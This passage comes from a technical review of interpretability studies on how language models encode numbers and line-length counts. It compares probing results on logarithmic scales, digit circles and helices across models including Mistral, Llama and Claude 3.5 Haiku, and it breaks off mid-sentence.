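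To test whether Mistral uses this code, Zhu and colleagues gave it four-digit additions and pushed the activations in layers 14 to 19 along the probe's direction for the answer. Mistral gave a larger answer in 73 per cent of problems, far more often than in a control that only lengthened the activations. Any larger answer counted as a success, including a change from 6,455 to 12,515 for 2,936 + 3,519. The direction therefore affects the size of the answer, but this experiment doesn't show that Mistral uses it to find the exact number.

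Their patching results suggest that the model uses digits instead. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, and a probe at each digit can estimate the value so far, such as 567 at the 7 in 5,678. In the problem 5,678 + 1,234, they replaced the activation at one digit with the activation from the same position in 9,999. Patching the final 8 changed the answer from 6,912 to 6,913, as if the first number had become 5,679. A probe could read 9,999 from the inserted activation, but only its last digit affected the answer.

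Later papers disagree about what this study found. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) correctly describes the result as linear in log-space. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) mentions the logarithmic target in its review of earlier work, but then presents its own results as contradicting the finding that models encode numbers linearly. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) cites the study for the assumption that numbers lie on a uniform linear scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues found linear targets predicted probe accuracy better than logarithmic ones, but they never made that comparison. Someone who reads only these later descriptions could conclude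 that there is experimental evidence for even spacing.

### Probes and stated answers

Yuchi and colleagues also probed for log₂ n in seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, to find out whether models can compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In Mistral 7B, one probe worked for both notations, with an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3 per cent. Counting digits alone would give a much larger error, so this probe must recover some of the leading digits as well as the length.

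However, the probe's direction depends on the training data. When the researchers trained a probe on one notation and tested it on the other, R² fell to 0.56 or 0.34. They explain that many directions fit data in only one notation. On numbers in real scientific papers, the best probe had an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19 per cent.

Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activation at the end of the question to test whether the models had compared the two numbers internally. The classifier identified the larger number in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The models' own answers were correct only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

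The two tests were unequal because the classifier learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the models were given one worked example. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which was the correct choice in that example. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. After fine-tuning on the same training set as the classifier, the models' average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 per cent. Much of the large apparent gap between what the models represent and what they can output may therefore reflect a lack of training on the task.

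The researchers then added the classifier's error to the training objective. This raised average accuracy further, to 95 per cent, though accuracy fell slightly in Llama 3.1. Better internal comparisons may therefore help a model answer. But Yuchi and colleagues didn't alter activations while the models were answering, and they acknowledge that their probes don't show how the models use the information.

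### Digits on circles

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make. It reports that when language models are asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, they are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. If the errors came from noise on a number line, many answers should be wrong by 1 or 2.

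When asked to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, Llama was wrong for 6 per cent of pairs that differed in the units, 3 per cent that differed in the tens and 8 per cent that differed in the hundreds. If Llama compared the numbers by size, pairs that differ in the hundreds, such as 121 and 821, should be much easier than pairs that differ in the units, such as 121 and 128.

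Levy and Geva then used a circular probe to look for digits in the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The probe is a linear map from the activation to two coordinates, trained to place the digit d at 36d degrees on a circle, so the angle gives the digit. They trained a separate probe for each digit position on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on 200 others. From layer 3 onwards, the probes recovered every digit in 91 per cent of numbers for Llama and 92 per cent for Mistral. When the researchers wrote the numbers in other bases, the score was typically below 20 per cent, although base 5 did better. A single circle with 2,000 positions gave the right number less than 1 per cent of the time.

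Levy and Geva conclude that the models represent digits instead of whole values, but their comparison requires far more precision from the whole-value probe than from the digit probe. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the digit circle, while neighbouring numbers are 0.18 degrees apart on the whole-value circle. An ordinary linear probe for numbers up to 2,000 could have an R² of 0.995 and still find the exact number only 1 per cent of the time. The whole-value probe's low score therefore shows that it can't recover exact values, but the activations may still contain a good estimate of size.

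*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast for three-digit arithmetic. Digits formed a circle in the deeper layers, and probes there recovered the model's output with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly.

To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems of the form "x + 0 =". At layer 3, they reversed the activation along the two directions of one probe, which moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle. For 375, reversing the tens digit should give 325. The output matched the prediction exactly in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and was close to it in about half. Moving the activation along a linear probe's direction to a chosen number gave the exact result less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles affect the answer, but the low rate of exact results means that other codes may also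 contribute, and Levy and Geva suggest that several redundant codes may coexist.

The digit circles may also be the same circles as in the helix. On a smooth circle with period 100, the numbers 40 to 49 occupy an arc of 32.4 degrees, whereas on a tens-digit circle they all share one point. The tens-digit probe is still correct if the angle is off by up to 18 degrees. If it centres each arc on the correct digit, the largest error is 16.2 degrees, so a noise-free circle with period 100 would give every tens digit correctly. A circle with period 1,000 would do the same for the hundreds. Reversing these smooth circles would add 50 or 500, as it would with digit circles. The results therefore support periodic features in base 10 but don't show that the models store separate digits. Smooth circles should produce more errors near boundaries, such as at 49 and 50, so the pattern of errors would be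 one way to distinguish them from digit circles.

### Exact values from number tokens

Kadlčík and colleagues studied input embeddings in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. They trained four probes and tested each on numbers left out of its training data.

Two probes used a single weighted sum, one to predict n and the other to predict the logarithm of n + 1. A prediction counted as correct only if it rounded to the right whole number. The other two probes chose between all 1,000 numbers. One described each candidate number by sines and cosines of different periods, and the other by its binary digits. Both learned to match these descriptions to the embeddings, so they could identify numbers they had never seen in training.

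The sinusoidal probe performed best, with nearly perfect accuracy in almost every model. Shuffling the embeddings reduced accuracy to zero, so the probe wasn't just fitting arbitrary vectors.

The comparison with the regressions is again uneven, because the sinusoidal probe reduces an embedding to 100 dimensions while each regression reduces it to one. The logarithmic probe must also be accurate to 0.1 per cent to identify 500 exactly. The binary probe is a fairer control because it has the same design as the sinusoidal one, so its lower accuracy is better evidence for periodic structure. Still, some of the waves are long enough to carry information about size, as the period-100 circle does in GPT-J, so the result doesn't exclude a magnitude code alongside the shorter waves.

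The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings showed little sign of periodicity and the sinusoidal probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic evidently does not require periodic input embeddings. Later layers might still create a periodic code, as GPT-J's first layer does when it improves the helix.

In the other models, Kadlčík and colleagues looked for a link between badly represented numbers and arithmetic errors. In OLMo 2 13B, 41 per cent of addition errors involved a number the probe had misidentified. In Llama 3 8B, the figure was 8 per cent for addition and zero for subtraction. The researchers also adjusted the embeddings of four misidentified numbers in Llama 3 1B to fit the wave pattern. The error rate for additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. This suggests the pattern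 affects the model's arithmetic, though four numbers are a small sample.

In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the hidden layers of six models. They took text containing arithmetic problems, dates, diagnostic codes and recipes, and replaced the numbers with random ones. The sinusoidal probes identified more than 90 per cent of the numbers in most cases and more than 70 per cent in all but three. Probes trained on this text also worked on bare sums, but probes trained on sums did worse on text. Studies that probe numbers in only one kind of prompt therefore warrant caution.

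The follow-up also partly covers the longer numbers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. When a number spanned several tokens, a probe could identify the preceding part from the activation at the last token 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens.

Štefánik and colleagues also present evidence that different models converge on the same code. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were identical across eight models. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the perfect score is partly a result of that choice. The similarity is still real, because other tokens agreed less at the same cutoff.

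To test for causal effects, the experimenters steered activations towards the pattern for the correct answer whenever a model had made a mistake. This corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and 42 per cent of division errors. Because the experimenters supplied the correct answer, the result shows that the later layers respond to this pattern, but not that the model had the right answer and failed to use it.

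### Spacing between powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues asked how far apart a model places numbers of very different sizes, whereas the digit and wave studies aimed to recover exact numbers. They used numbers from 1 to 20 and from narrow ranges around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each prompt gave a few examples of a number equalling itself, then the test number and an equals sign. They recorded the activation at the last equals sign and projected it onto one dimension.

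Their scaling index, β, measures how the gaps between groups change from one power of ten to the next. On an evenly spaced scale, each gap is ten times as large as the one before, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps are equal and β is 1. If β is less than 1, the gaps shrink, so the scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

They made projections with PCA, which ignores the numbers' values, and with partial least squares (PLS), which finds a direction along which position varies as closely as possible with the number. The table gives β for both, at the layer where each projection fitted best. It also gives the rank correlation for PCA, which is 1 when the projection puts all the numbers in the right order.

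| Model | Rank correlation, PCA | β, PCA | β, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Mistral's scale is almost exactly logarithmic with PCA and closer to even spacing with PLS, although the PLS estimate is very uncertain. AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer PCA because PLS uses the numbers' values to choose its direction, which distorts the spacing. That is a good reason not to treat the PLS result as the model's own scale. But PCA isn't neutral either, because its direction depends on which numbers the researchers include. It also captured only 31 to 60 per cent of the spread in these activations, so other dimensions could contain circles. For Llama 3.1 8B, the value of β means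 little because the projection hardly put the numbers in order.

The number of digits is a possible confound because it rises by one with each power of ten and would produce equal gaps by itself. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis with random strings of letters matched to the numbers in length. These strings also lined up by length in Mistral and Pythia, with rank correlations of 0.89, but the correlations were only 0.45 in Llama 2 and 0.11 in GPT-2. Length therefore can't explain all the results, but it may explain much of the ordering in some models. Comparing individual numbers such as 999 and 1,000 could help, because they are almost equal but differ in length, so a code for length would separate them sharply. Averaging over each group hides any such jump.

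### Distances between round numbers

Cacioli, in a single-author preprint, measured distances in the full activation space instead of projecting onto one direction. The main experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and 26 numbers:

- every whole number from 1 to 10
- 15
- the multiples of 10 from 20 to 100
- 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000

Each number appeared in five short sentences, and Cacioli averaged the activations at the number's last token. The 26 averages give 325 pairwise distances. Cacioli tested whether these distances grew with the difference between the two numbers, between their logarithms, or between their values raised to some power.

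The logarithm fitted the distances better than the linear scale in all 16 layers of the second half of both models. In the layers of Llama where the logarithm fitted best, it explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variance in the distances, against 14 to 32 per cent for the linear scale. The logarithm also fitted better in Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, but the fit was weaker. This is stronger evidence of compression than a linear probe can provide, because the analysis did not use a probe to select a direction.

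The explanation for the compression is less certain. Cacioli attributes it to efficient coding, the theory that a scale should give more room to common values. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of whole numbers fell roughly as n to the power −0.77. Under this theory, the best scale would be a power function with an exponent of 0.23. The fitted exponent was 0.01 for all three models, which is practically a logarithm, but this may be the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. Cacioli notes that a causal test would require training models on altered number frequencies.

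The choice of numbers listed above creates another problem, which Cacioli doesn't discuss. Of the 17 values from 10 upwards, 16 are multiples of 10 and so share the same point on any circle with a period of 2, 5 or 10. These circles add nothing to the 120 distances between those 16 numbers. On these circles, a single digit such as 7 is also equally far from 20 and 700. The study could therefore hardly have detected the periods most prominent in the helix.

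The next table shows how the choice of pairs affects what a study can detect. The first two pairs come from Cacioli's list, and the other two contain numbers that aren't on it.

| Pair | Logarithmic distance | Circle, T = 10 | Circle, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 10 and 90 | 2.20 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 47 and 48 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 47 and 57 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.62 |

A logarithmic code places 47 much closer to 48 than to 57, while a circle with period 10 places it closer to 57. Cacioli's numbers include no pairs like these above 10. The numbers could still have revealed a circle with period 100, because it would place 10 closer to 90 than to 50.

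The study's controls don't remove this doubt. In one control, the logarithm accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances and the number of digits for 8 to 15 per cent, but this doesn't test whether the particular digits matter. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns if the three scales fitted poorly, with an R² below 0.20 in most layers. The lowest value was 0.68, so Cacioli didn't run that analysis. A good logarithmic fit can't rule out circles, especially when the tested numbers don't change position on them.

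### A direction that matters early

Cacioli also tested whether the models use a magnitude direction to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Cacioli found the direction with a linear probe for the logarithm, moved activations along it, and measured the change in the probability of each answer. Ten random directions served as controls.

At layer 5 of Llama, the magnitude direction changed the answer's probability 4.1 times as much as the random directions did. At layer 23, where the distances fitted the logarithm best, the ratio was only 1.2. The paper gives two different values for the change at layer 23, so the ratios are safer to use. Cacioli concludes that Llama doesn't use the layers with the clearest geometry for comparison, and suggests that the geometry in the late layers may help to predict the text that follows.

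The contrast is much weaker in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22. Even in Llama, the early effect changed the probability by only 2.8 percentage points. The probe's direction is also uncertain. With 4,096 coordinates and 26 numbers, the probe fitted its training data perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted it too. Cacioli found that the first principal component correlated with the logarithm, which makes the direction more plausible but not unique. The late layers could also use magnitude in a way that doesn't depend on a single direction.

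Timing is another possible reason for the weak late effect. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the number tokens in Mistral had a large effect before layer 14. After layer 20, only changes at the last token of the prompt mattered. Cacioli measured the distances at the number's own token. If the intervention was at that token too, the model had probably already passed the information on by layer 23, whatever code it used. Zhu and colleagues remarked that models remember number values at most token positions but don't use them. Cacioli mistakenly cites this as a finding about late layers.

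### Where the findings conflict

Most of these results would fit a mixed code, with one direction for the logarithm of a number and several circles for its digits. A probe for log₂ n would find the direction, and circular or sinusoidal probes would find the circles. PCA on numbers of very different sizes could pick out the logarithm first, and distances between round numbers would not reveal the circles with the shortest periods. The proposed code would be a helix with a logarithmic axis instead of an evenly spaced one, but none of these studies fitted that curve.

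The linear code reported by Zhu and colleagues mostly doesn't contradict the logarithmic one reported by AlQuabeh and colleagues, because Zhu's linear probe predicted the logarithm of the number. Cacioli tries to reconcile the two by arguing that linear probes still work on a logarithmic curve because it is nearly straight over short stretches, but this explanation isn't needed.

The studies conflict about precision. Zhu and colleagues' probes rarely came within 1 per cent of the correct value, so they considered whether models may encode numbers only approximately. For numbers with a single token, the nearly perfect results of Kadlčík and colleagues rule this out in most of the models they tested. The question is still open for numbers of up to ten digits.

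Findings about spacing also conflict. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the first principal component in GPT-J rises roughly linearly for numbers from 0 to 99. If a logarithmic direction dominated that range, the curve would rise steeply at first and then flatten. The difference could come from the model, the prompt or the choice of numbers. The studies that found logarithmic spacing covered a much wider range and included relatively more small values.

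Two studies of how Llama 3 8B compares numbers are harder to reconcile. When Levy and Geva gave it pairs of numerals, a larger difference didn't make the choice easier. When Cacioli had the instruction-tuned version compare quantities in different formats, it was right 75 per cent of the time if one quantity was 5 per cent larger than the other, and 89 per cent if it was three times as large. This resembles the ratio effect in animals and people. Llama may compare digits when it has two numerals and rely on rough size when the formats differ, but the results could also differ because the studies used different versions of the model and different prompts.

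## A curved code for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the language-model studies described so far, the numbers appeared in the prompt, but a model may also need a quantity that the text never states. Many plain-text documents, such as emails and court rulings, have line breaks at a fixed width, and a model that continues one has to predict where the next break comes. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They report that the model represents the number of characters on the current line as a position on one curve and the line width as a position on another, and compares the two by rotating one curve against the other.

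### Deciding whether a word fits

One of their prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would take nine more with its space, so it doesn't fit and the right continuation is a line break. Claude gives the break a probability of 0.79. In a second version, the element is number 50, and "tin" comes next because it takes only four characters with its space.

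People can see how much room is left on a line, but a language model receives a list of integers, one per token, that doesn't show how many characters each token has. The line width is also implicit, since each earlier line shows only that its own words fitted and that the next word didn't. To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters on the current line so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

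The researchers tested this on ordinary prose rewrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, Claude predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

### Ten features and one curve

The analysis began with a dictionary of 10 million features, which approximates each of Claude's activations as a sum of a few active features. Ten features in the early layers tracked the character count. Each was active over one range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlapped, so two features were usually active at once. At the word "called", for example, one active feature covered roughly 35 to 55 characters and another roughly 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, just as the tuning curves of monkeys' number neurons are wider for larger numbers.

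Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the ranges are probably not an artifact of one dictionary. But some features respond to more than the count. Of three features active at about 20 to 45 characters, one responded at every line width, one responded more strongly on wide lines, and one responded more strongly near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95 per cent of the variance in the averages, which excludes the differences between tokens at the same count. The averages form a curve that resembles a helix on the first three components and twists in a more complicated way on the other three.

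The ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same code. Each feature contributes its own direction in activation space, with a strength that depends on the count. As the count moves from one feature's range into the next, the first contribution shrinks and the second grows, so their sum moves from the first direction towards the second. A reconstruction of the averages from the ten features alone stays close to the original curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. A population of tuned neurons traces a curved path in the same way.

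To test whether Claude uses the curve, they removed the curve's main dimensions from one early layer. This greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. They also changed Claude's count for the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for a different count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to alter whether Claude broke the line. The second test used a single prompt, but together the two tests are good evidence that the curve affects line breaking.

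### Why the curve bends

After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues note that this fit doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line. The probe's typical error would be about 5 characters if all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common. A classifier that chose among all 150 counts also had a typical error of 5, so the early estimate is imprecise with either method.

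The researchers explain the bending as a way to save room. A straight line of the same length would separate neighbouring counts at least as well, but it would extend much further from its centre. Suppose neighbouring counts must be one unit apart. On a straight line, 1 and 150 are each 74.5 units from the middle. If the counts go once round a circle instead, each is about 24 units from the centre. A curve in six dimensions can combine three equal circles, on which the counts go round once, twice and three times, and each count is then only about 11 units from the centre. If the activations can't exceed a certain size, neighbours on this curve can be nearly seven times as far apart as on the line.

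The size of an activation vector matters because transformers rescale their activations before each layer. Two points far out on the same ray end up almost together after rescaling, since they differ only in their distance from the centre. A curve that keeps all counts at a similar distance from the centre avoids this.

The drawback is that distance no longer increases steadily with the difference between two counts. In the example with three circles, the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) is 0.63 for counts that are 10 apart and −0.44 for counts that are 30 apart, then rises to 0 for counts that are 50 apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this rise and fall "ringing". In Claude's activations, similarity also falls below zero as the difference between counts grows, then becomes positive again.

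"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" shows that ringing follows from packing many points into few dimensions. In one simulation, 100 points were placed on a sphere in six dimensions, and each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippling curve with two rings of raised similarity. The simulation helps explain the shape, but it also means that a rippling curve is weak evidence for any particular algorithm. PCA can also introduce curves when data change smoothly, so the interventions are more important evidence than the plots.

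### How attention heads count characters

Claude 3.5 Haiku builds the character count mainly with attention heads, which affect it four times as much as the neurons do, according to the archival version of the paper by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026). The heads start from the token embeddings, which already contain each token's length.

An important head in the first layer attends to the previous line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The amount of attention still on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens the line holds so far. The head's output corresponds to that number times four, the typical length of a token in characters, adjusted if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short. Other heads make this switch at different distances from the line break.

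Each of these heads moves the activation along a nearly straight line, and the sum of their outputs forms the curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Rotating one curve against another

At each line break, Claude's activation represents the length of the line that just ended, also on a curve. An attention head compares this length with the current character count by computing a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head attends to that key's token.

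The researchers found heads whose weights rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In a simple example, each character moves the point 2 degrees around a circle, so a count of 45 is at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If the head turns every count by 10 degrees, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50, and a count of 115 lines up with a width of 120. The dot product of the rotated count and the width is then greatest when five characters are left, whatever the width.

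In Claude, the count and width vectors are weakly aligned before the rotation, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the rotation, the best-matched pairs have a similarity of nearly 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a code with one dimension couldn't support this comparison. Multiplying count by width gives 2,250 when a 50-character line holds 45 characters and has room for 5 more, but 9,000 when a 150-character line holds 60 and has room for 90 more. The argument is sound if each side is a single number, but a head could also use a constant as a second coordinate. If i is the count and k is the width, the query (i, 1) and the key (1, −k) have the dot product i − k, which rises steadily as the line fills. A head can therefore compare count with width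 without a curve, but a curve lets it respond most at one chosen distance from the end of the line.

Claude has several such heads, usually in sets of about three, and each set covers a range of distances. One head alone gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters are left. The others vary most at different distances, and the sum of all three outputs separates every value. Two principal components explain 92 per cent of the variance in the resulting code for characters left. Removing these two dimensions again mainly affected the prediction of line breaks, and changing the value within them altered Claude's prediction for the aluminum prompt.

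### Adding the length of the next word

About nine-tenths of the way through the network, Claude's activations represent both the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next token. The two quantities lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, with much less curvature than the earlier count. If they are plotted as the axes of a graph, then with 8 characters left, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" is at (8, 4). The diagonal where the two values are equal separates words that fit from words that don't, so a single weighted sum is enough to determine whether the next word fits.

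Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from the average activations and tested it on real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, which means that, given a random token that a line break should follow and a random one that it shouldn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because Claude predicts a different next word. The researchers acknowledge that their account is incomplete for words made of several tokens.

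The researchers used their account to look for inputs that should disrupt the count. One was "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code, where it makes sense to count from that point. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, some counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and Claude no longer reliably predicted the next break. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had moderate effects and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly delimiters or strings from code, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away. These results support the proposed role of the heads but don't test the curve itself.

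### The comparison with number neurons and place cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular place. They compare the features for the number of characters remaining to boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. They also relate the features' widening ranges to the way brains represent number. They describe these parallels as suggestive but imperfect.

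The codes are alike in form. In each, many elements with overlapping ranges represent one quantity, and the pattern of activity across neighbouring elements identifies the value. The ranges also widen at higher counts, as they do in number neurons, but this doesn't show that Claude places counts on a logarithmic scale. The study didn't compare scales and, as in the monkey recordings, noise that grows with the count could widen the ranges even on an evenly spaced scale.

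The researchers also measured different things. Place cells and number neurons are individual cells, whereas a feature is a direction that a dictionary extracts from the activity of a whole layer, so a single neuron in Claude need not have a matching tuning curve. Number neurons also respond to sets of dots that differ in size and arrangement, while the count features track a position on a line of text. Claude has similarly shaped curves for the row and column numbers of tables, but this does not show that one set of features represents number in general.

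The character-count curve's resemblance to the helix in GPT-J is mostly visual. Unlike the helix, the curve has no known link to decimal digits, and packing the counts into few dimensions is enough to explain its turns.

### Counting down in Llama

Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a similar mechanism in the open model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is much larger than most models studied in this field. They asked it for sentences with a given number of words that ended in a given word. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached.

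The same heads are active when the prompt only implies a length, for example by listing several random strings of equal length. Replacing the activations at the ends of the earlier strings changed the length the model predicted for the next one. The keys for target length and the queries for current position lie on similar curves with ringing. In two of the three heads, the query for each position is most similar to the key for about the same target length. The third head is skewed towards longer targets, so it responds earlier. These results make it less likely that the alignment is unique to Claude, although the evidence for the shape of the curves comes from similarities and PCA plots, not from altering the shape.

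### Training a model towards a helix

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, asked whether a tidier curve would improve line breaking in Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 5, three principal components explain 96.8 per cent of the variance in the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Two of them rotate with the count and the third rises almost steadily. Removing these three dimensions increased the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect.

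The target for training was an ideal helix, which places the count n at

(cos 2πn/155, sin 2πn/155, n/155)

The researchers chose the period of 155 to match the curve already in the model, so the target makes slightly less than one turn over the 150 counts. They trained a small set of added weights in the first six layers to move the average activation for each count towards its place on the helix. This training did not reward correct line breaks. For comparison, they trained the same number of added weights on ordinary next-token prediction.

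Line breaking did improve. The table gives the average distance between the predicted break and the correct width, for lines of up to 300 characters. Training used widths from 20 to 150.

| Training target | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| No added training | 13.5 |
| Next token (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Circle without the linear term | 8.2 |
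| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |

Training towards the helix removed almost half of the error. Ordinary fine-tuning did better overall, but the difference was only about 0.4 characters once the prompt contained five or more earlier lines. Training towards the helix also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4 to 62.5 per cent, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.5 to 49.8 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning left both almost unchanged.

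Todd and colleagues regard the improvement as support for the earlier accounts of how models count. Their controls suggest that most of it comes from representing the count more clearly, whatever shape the representation takes. Training a linear probe's output to match the count gave 90 per cent of the helix's improvement. The remaining difference of 0.6 characters is larger than the variation between training runs, so the helix has a small advantage.

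The helix coordinates also account for little of the improvement. When the researchers copied all three from the trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, so training must have changed something useful outside those coordinates. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error most, but it raised the fit to the ideal helix only from an R² of 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after helix training.

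The dimensions of the ideal helix also differ from those of the curve that PCA found. The researchers located the helix by training linear probes for its three coordinates. Removing the directions these probes used had little effect at widths up to 150, although removing the three principal components had a large effect. Training towards an ideal helix within the principal components barely helped, leaving an error of 13.2 characters. The count affects where Llama breaks a line, but these results give little reason to think that the count has to lie on a helix.

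## Periodic shapes that a model may not use

Researchers often take peaks in a Fourier spectrum as the first sign of a periodic number code. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that learn a vector for each word from the words around it. Even the counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks.

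The likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others. A list of number frequencies with a bump at every tenth number has a peak at period 10 but doesn't distinguish 17 from 18. Because peaks can come from the statistics of text, they don't show that a network has learned anything about last digits.

### Peaks with and without separable digits

To find out which networks do separate last digits, Fu and colleagues trained several designs on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Most had about 300 million parameters, and all had a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict a number's residue from its embedding, and tested it on numbers left out of its training data. They report Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

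κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

For any period T, a κ of 0 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect. The table compares a transformer, two recurrent networks (which process text one token at a time and keep a running memory) and the list of frequencies.

| Source | Peak at period 10 | κ, mod 2 | κ, mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (newer recurrent network) | Yes | 95 | 78 |
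| LSTM (older recurrent network) | Yes, larger than the transformer's | Chance | Chance |
| Token frequencies | Yes | Chance | Chance |

A κ of 85 for mod 10 means the classifier got 87 per cent of last digits right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Excluding embeddings, the LSTM had 101 million parameters and the transformer 189 million. The two models were also trained with different optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights, when the transformer scored 85. With the LSTM's optimizer, the transformer scored 72, still far above chance, so the optimizer doesn't explain the LSTM's failure.

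The LSTM's design seems to matter. Cutting the network from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised κ to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10.

### Why a peak is not enough

A Fourier peak at period 10 depends on the average embedding for each last digit. For the numbers from 0 to 999, the total strength at period 10 and its overtones is 1,000 times the variance of these ten averages. Classifying individual numbers by last digit is harder, because it also depends on how widely the embeddings scatter around the average for their digit.

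Fu and colleagues prove a theorem in two parts. The first part is that if the strength at a period and its overtones is zero, no linear probe can predict the residue better than chance. This is true for logistic regression, the probe they used, because the group averages are equal, so the best fit sets every weight to zero. Other linear boundaries can sometimes do better than chance. Suppose three even numbers are at −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers are at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a boundary at zero puts four of the six numbers on the correct side.

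The second part says that a network can have as much strength at a period as we like while every linear classifier stays close to chance. The proof constructs an example on a single line. Write each number as n = r + 10m, where r is the units digit and m is the rest, so 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. Its position on the line is

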